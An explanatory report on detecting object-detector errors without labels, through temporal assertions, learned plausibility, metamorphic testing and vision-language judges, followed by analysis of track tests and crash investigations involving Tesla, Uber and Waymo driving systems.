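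A program can also use a contradiction to correct the error. If the vehicle's box is 400 pixels from the left edge in frame 8 and 440 in frame 12, the program can fill in boxes at 410, 420 and 430 in the frames between. The team trained SSD on 1,000 frames from the street video, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, using corrections of this kind and no human labels. AP was 49.9, compared with 34.4 for an SSD trained only on COCO's still photographs, so some of the gain may come from training on images from the same camera.

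### Learning what is plausible

Someone has to choose the limits in a hand-written rule and decide which of its alarms to check first. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, derived both from labels that an organisation already has. Their program, Fixy, joins boxes that belong to the same object into a track. From the old labels it learns how common each volume and speed is for each class, then scores a track by the average logarithm of these likelihoods:

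score = (1/n) Σ ln p_i

In their example, a lidar detector reports a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods of these three values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is −1.17. If the second box had an unusual volume with a likelihood of 0.01, the score would fall to −2.39.

A plausible track with no human label is probably a real object that the annotators missed. The team manually searched for such objects in a public driving dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which had paid a specialist firm for the labels. They found missing labels in 32 of the 46 validation scenes, or about 70%. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car.

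In the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for a hand-written assertion whose alarms the team sorted by confidence. To measure recall, the team exhaustively checked one 15-second scene of its own. Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects, or 75%, but with so few objects, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 88%.

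Fixy can also search unlabeled footage for a detector's errors by ranking the least plausible tracks first. The team first removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions could find. Of Fixy's top ten suggestions in five Lyft scenes, 82% were still real errors, compared with 42% when the team picked predictions with borderline confidence. One of the errors Fixy found was a truck's box that was present in every frame but varied in a way a real truck's would not.

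Because Fixy learns from ordinary traffic, it may flag unusual but correct detections as errors. For example, a lorry with an oversized load has an improbable volume, so Fixy could rank a correct detection of it high among suspected errors. If the annotators had missed the same lorry, Fixy could rank it low among suspected missing labels.

### Adding an object that should change nothing

Metamorphic testing works on single photographs. The tester changes a photograph in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the model's output changes to match. For example, mirroring the photograph should mirror the boxes. If it doesn't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

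Wang and Su (2020), in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, test detectors against the rule that adding an object to a picture should not affect the detection of the others. Their program, MetaOD, extracts objects from pictures, selects one and inserts it into a new background so that the result looks natural. It runs the detector on the picture before and after the insertion, ignores any detection of the inserted object and checks whether the other detections match. The method needs no access to the detector's internals, so it also suits commercial detection services.

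Suppose a detector reports three cars and a cyclist in a picture. After the program adds a pedestrian to an empty stretch of pavement, the detector reports three cars and the pedestrian, but no cyclist. Either it missed a real cyclist in the second picture or it reported a nonexistent one in the first. The program can detect the error without a label, but a person has to look at the picture to determine which error it is.

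The inserted object must not cover any other object. Otherwise, many of the changes in the output would involve objects hidden by the insertion, as in the experiments with pasted elephants. Unnatural edges around the inserted object can also change the output, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fault on real streets than a detector losing sight of a vehicle in an unedited video.

### Objects that leave no contradiction

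If a detector misses an object in every frame and through every camera, these comparisons don't reveal the error because the outputs agree. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Inserting a pedestrian elsewhere doesn't usually help either, because the missed object is absent from the detections both before and after the insertion.

Checking for gaps between frames can't reveal objects that the detector never reports, which matters most for blind spots. Suppose 100 people lying on the ground each appear in 20 frames of a recording. The detector never reports 60 of them, and reports the other 40 in all but one frame each. It has missed 1,240 of 2,000 possible detections, or 62%. A perfect check for gaps would find only 40 of those misses. Someone who counted only the people the detector tracked would put its miss rate at 5%, or 40 of 800.

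Late detections are easier to recover. If the detector first reports a fallen person from 10 metres away, a program could track that person backwards through the earlier frames of the stored recording.

### A second sensor or a second model

Lidar can reveal an object that every camera missed, because it measures distance with its own light and doesn't depend on colour or contrast. The "agree" assertion uses lidar this way. But glass and mirrors disturb lidar, and distant objects return few points. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, keeps a vehicle's label only if at least five laser points hit the vehicle. In an audit against the simulator's exact pixels, the labels covered 98.0% of visible vehicle regions of at least 400 pixels, but 79.2% of those of at least 50 pixels.

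A lidar detector is also a trained model, so it may fail on an overturned lorry for the same reason as a camera detector. The raw lidar points are a more independent check on the camera detector, since anything that rises above the road is an obstacle whatever its class.

A separately trained camera model costs less than a sensor, but its errors may overlap with the first model's. If two detectors each miss 5% of objects independently, both miss 0.25% of objects. If half of each detector's misses are objects too hard for either to detect, both miss at least 2.5%. Such overlap is realistic, since the four detectors that Chen and colleagues tested on KITTI shared most of their worst slices.

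*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares differently built perception models in a vehicle and records the scenes where they disagree, so that engineers can use those scenes for training. The monitor's first evaluation was qualitative and gave no error rate.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how often errors recur, though the task was not detection or segmentation: vision-language models had to click on a target in a picture. Between 64% and 83% of a model's errors recurred when the researchers asked the same model again. Asking GPT-6.1 a second time exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while asking a different model exposed 14.

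### Vision-language models as the second opinion

A vision-language model has learned from far more varied pictures than a street-scene detector, so it is a natural candidate for the second model. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) tested how well several of these models could check labels. A detector called DETR first flags every place where its output conflicts with a label. Their program then draws the disputed box on the picture, crops the area around it and asks the vision-language model whether the box contains the named object and fits it well.

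To know the right answers, the team corrupted about 30% of the labels in a KITTI test set by shifting boxes, swapping classes, deleting labels and adding false ones. These are the results for the whole process:

| Judge | Errors found | Flagged labels that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 80% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 45% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, trained further on this task | 92% | 94% |

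GPT-4.1 recognised 95% of the swapped classes and 80% of the deleted labels among the conflicts it was given, but only 59% of the shifted boxes. The further-trained Llama also helped when the detector was poor. On nuImages, a larger driving dataset, only 19% of DETR's flags were real errors. Filtering with Llama raised this to 78% but lowered the share of errors found from 86% to 77%.

Vasa and colleagues tested random corruptions, which may be easier to recognise than real mistakes, and removed heavily hidden objects from KITTI. Their figures also cover only errors in labels. Researchers could ask a vision-language model much the same question about a tracker's candidates in unlabelled footage, but its error rate could be quite different. The model would check only the places that another program had picked out, so it would miss any object that never became a candidate.

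*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to check the scene for hazards that a car's ordinary software may not recognize. On video, the model had a recall of about 77% and an F1 of 50.8%, which implies that about 62% of its alarms were false. Heavy compression reduced the time per answer to 0.8 seconds but also reduced recall on video to 10.6%, against a target of 90%. The study warns against using the model as the only safety layer.

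A vision-language model can also invent objects, overlook them or refuse to process an image. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring a model's errors against labelled images before anyone relies on it in a car. For the paper's test, two people labelled 1,000 nuScenes images by hand, because other researchers had reported errors in the dataset's labels.

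## Track tests and crash investigations

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its detector may not be at fault. In a finished system, the detector's output goes to a tracker, then to a program that predicts where each object will go, and finally to a planner that decides whether to brake. In most cars, a human driver must also watch the road. Any of these components or the driver can fail, and each can sometimes make up for another's failure. Track tests measure what the whole system does in a few chosen conditions. Crash investigators start from one failure and work backwards through the car's records.

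### A dummy in reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each had automatic emergency braking, which should stop the car without the driver's help when it detects a pedestrian ahead. The cars approached an adult dummy on a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark.

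The dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. It wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or to the 20 lux recommended by US federal guidance. The cars used low beams in 24 conditions and high beams in two more, for a total of 26. Each car made up to three runs per condition, but the team stopped early after two consecutive runs with almost full braking or almost none.

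The cars hit the dummy in 99 of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 46 of 55, the Mazda CX-5 in 52 of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 1 of 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much each car slowed on average before reaching the dummy. Any figure below 100% means that at least one run ended in a collision. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams:

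| Car and clothing | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda, reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda, reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Mazda, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips had the clearest effect. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, but not at all when the dummy wore strips. The speed, route and lighting were the same, so the difference must have come from what the sensors recorded. Strips on the joints help human drivers because they move in a pattern people recognise as walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have treated the strips as separate fragments. Road workers wear similar strips, but usually on bright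 orange or yellow clothing, which the team didn't test.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the Honda slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, but each figure in the table comes from at most six runs, and the team did no significance tests.

The Subaru, which uses two cameras and no radar, did best. The Honda and the Mazda each had a camera and radar, but three cars are too few to compare sensor types. The Honda did poorly even though it had earned the second-highest grade in IIHS's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that carmakers may design their systems too narrowly around the standard dummy, much as some detectors seem to fit COCO too closely.

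A second set of track tests, by the American motoring organisation AAA, also used a pedestrian dummy and a speed of 25 mph. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy at night in 60% of AAA's 2025 tests, up from none in 2019. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that high-visibility clothing again had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### How much a clean record proves

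Suppose a car avoids the dummy in every one of *n* independent runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 30 runs without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. A car that hits one pedestrian in ten would pass all 30 runs about 4% of the time.

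| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Forester's 53 runs over 26 conditions are consistent with two runs in every condition except one, which had three. Two runs without a collision are weak evidence about any single condition. Pooling all 53 runs, which included one collision, gives an upper limit of nearly 9% on the collision rate, but only if every condition is equally hard, which is the assumption the trial was meant to test.

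The one collision was also more serious than IIHS's description suggests. IIHS states that the Forester slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but 82% is the average for all the runs with strips at 10 lux, and the others all reached 100%. If there were five runs, the car slowed by only about 10% in the failed one. That is consistent with the overall average of 98% in Kidd and Spivey's paper, whereas a reduction of 80% in that run would have put the average above 99%.

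The rule also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the situations that matter. Thirty runs without a failure, all with one dummy on one track, put an upper bound on the failure rate for that dummy on that track, but they provide no evidence about the rate for a person in a wheelchair.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober filmed a Tesla Model Y driving at a wall showing a picture of the road behind it. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on during the approach, and the car went through the wall. A second car, which had lidar, stopped.

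The video is good evidence that this car, with this software, could drive into a wall painted to look like a road, because one failure is enough to show that. It doesn't show how often that would happen, or how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), would have performed, since Rober didn't use it. The lidar car's success is weaker evidence than the Tesla's failure, because one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

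Viewers also argued about whether Autopilot had switched itself off just before the impact. Either way, it had not braked while there was still time to stop. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with FSD. A Model Y with an older computer didn't react to the wall, while a Cybertruck with a newer computer and newer software stopped. The result seems to depend on the hardware and software version, although this comparison too rests on very few runs.

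The video doesn't prove that cameras can't detect such a wall, because successive frames from one camera contain evidence that the scene is flat, whether or not the software uses it. Suppose the wall is 40 m away and shows a car that seems to be 100 m away. After the Tesla moves 10 m closer, everything on the wall looks 40/30 = 1.33 times as large. A real car 100 m away would look only 100/90 = 1.11 times as large.

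### The white trailer in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. This became the popular explanation, and it is plausible because a network can easily confuse a blank white surface with sky.

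The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reached a different conclusion. Its full report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), covers the truck, both drivers and the car's automation. The truck had turned across the car's path. The car's driver had set the cruise control to 74 mph nearly two minutes before the crash, and neither he nor Autopilot changed the speed after that. He had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

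The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that the design of Tesla's system had permitted this overreliance, according to the NTSB announcement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017).

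The board found that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. Mobileye, which supplied the camera technology, said at the time that emergency braking systems of that generation were built to prevent rear-end collisions. The system might therefore have failed to identify a dark trailer too. Testing whether the colour mattered would require running the same software on the same scene with a trailer of another colour.

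A similar crash in March 2019 further weakens the popular explanation. A Tesla drove under a semitrailer crossing a road in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver died. The crash happened at about 6:17 a.m., before sunrise, so a bright sky can't explain it. The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It also cited the design of Tesla's system and the company's failure to limit its use to the conditions it was designed for.

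### Changing labels in Tempe

The software in the Florida crash never identified the truck, but a test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, including cameras, radar and lidar. The crash killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

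The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
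| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed the object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but without that history the software treated her as an object that was either standing still or following its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

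Uber's car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the pedestrian, about 110 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 m to stop from that speed, so it had to start braking roughly 1.4 seconds before reaching her. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because false alarms had been making its cars brake needlessly, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

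Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

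A metric that measured only whether the detector found an object would have counted this as a success. The unstable classification mattered mainly because of how the prediction software used it. A tracker that kept her earlier positions, whatever the label, could have shown that something was moving into the car's path.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and moved to a camera-only system. Glare, fog and dust can degrade a camera's picture, so the company added a program to detect when this happens. The program may miss a degraded picture, or it may raise so many false alarms that drivers ignore it.

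The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that FSD either didn't detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

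The alleged defect is that the system failed to warn the driver, which is a separate failure from missing the vehicle. Tests on artificially corrupted photographs mostly measure missed objects. A detector may unavoidably miss a car in thick dust, but if the system detects that its image is poor, it can warn the driver to take over. Detecting this is hard, though, as the segmenters' unreliable confidence values on ACDC showed.

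Tesla began work on an update to the program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the program.

Tesla has also claimed that a breakthrough it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Elon Musk has said the network reads the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture. This could help where processing turns several bright levels into the same white, but it can't recover detail where the light exceeds what the sensor can measure or where dust blocks the view. In March 2026 the regulator didn't know when Tesla had released the update to its degradation program or which cars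 had it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the regulator has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. NHTSA has not yet found that the cars are defective.

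NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several of them ask for the kind of measurement that researchers would want:

- How many correct and false alarms the degradation program raised, how many bad pictures it overlooked, and how many of its training and test images showed fog, glare or dust.
- The greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
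- Whether attempts to reduce needless braking led the system to miss more real hazards.
- Why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

In the letter, the regulator also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that radar had helped in some cases, but it doesn't show how many, or whether radar had caused false alarms in others. The regulator also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

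Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce needless braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an October 2026 article, treats the analysis as still open.

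### Gates, chains and a utility pole

Waymo's driverless taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, but they have had trouble with thin obstacles. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions, none of which had caused injuries. Waymo said a software update had already reduced the risk.

Thin objects are hard for both cameras and lidar to detect. To a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a chain 1 cm thick and 30 m away is only two-thirds of a pixel high. Lidar scan lines spaced 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 cm apart at that distance, so a horizontal chain can lie between two of them. The chain becomes easier to detect as the car approaches, but the car has less time to respond.

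A self-driving car can detect a thin obstacle and still hit it. In 2024, Waymo recalled its software after one of its taxis drove into a utility pole in Phoenix at low speed. The company said the software had given the pole a low damage score, which meant a collision with it was predicted to cause little harm. More training pictures of poles would not have corrected that score.

### Crashes without a denominator

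Nine crashes among millions of cars could be a high or low rate, depending on how many miles Tesla's drivers covered in glare, fog and dust with FSD engaged. Nine crashes in 10 million miles would be almost one per million miles, while nine in 900 million would be one per 100 million. A fair judgement would also need the crash rate of similar cars driven by people in the same conditions.

The July letter includes a request for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. This data would help, but it wouldn't give the crash rate in fog, because the request doesn't separate miles in fog from miles in clear weather. The requested period also starts after the fatal crash of November 2023.

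The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If Tesla recorded only half of the crashes, the true rate would be twice the calculated one. Comparing crash rates before and after an update would also be misleading if Tesla had become better at finding crashes in between.

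Emergency braking has better crash evidence, because researchers can compare crash rates for cars with and without it. According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads. The track results fit this pattern, but researchers can't calculate the percentage reduction in real crashes from them, because test designers choose how often each kind of clothing and lighting appears.

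Outsiders often can't check a carmaker's explanation of a crash. Land Line found that nearly all 55 documents on the regulator's page for the Tesla inquiry were either completely redacted or contained requests for redaction. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. A false alarm, a planning fault or an action by the driver could stop a car like that, but Tesla redacted the reasons.

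In October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on. If it was, the software may have missed the patrol car, detected it too late, or detected it and failed to brake, and the driver-monitoring system should also have noticed that he was asleep. Investigators would need the car's logs to tell these failures apart, as they did in Tempe.
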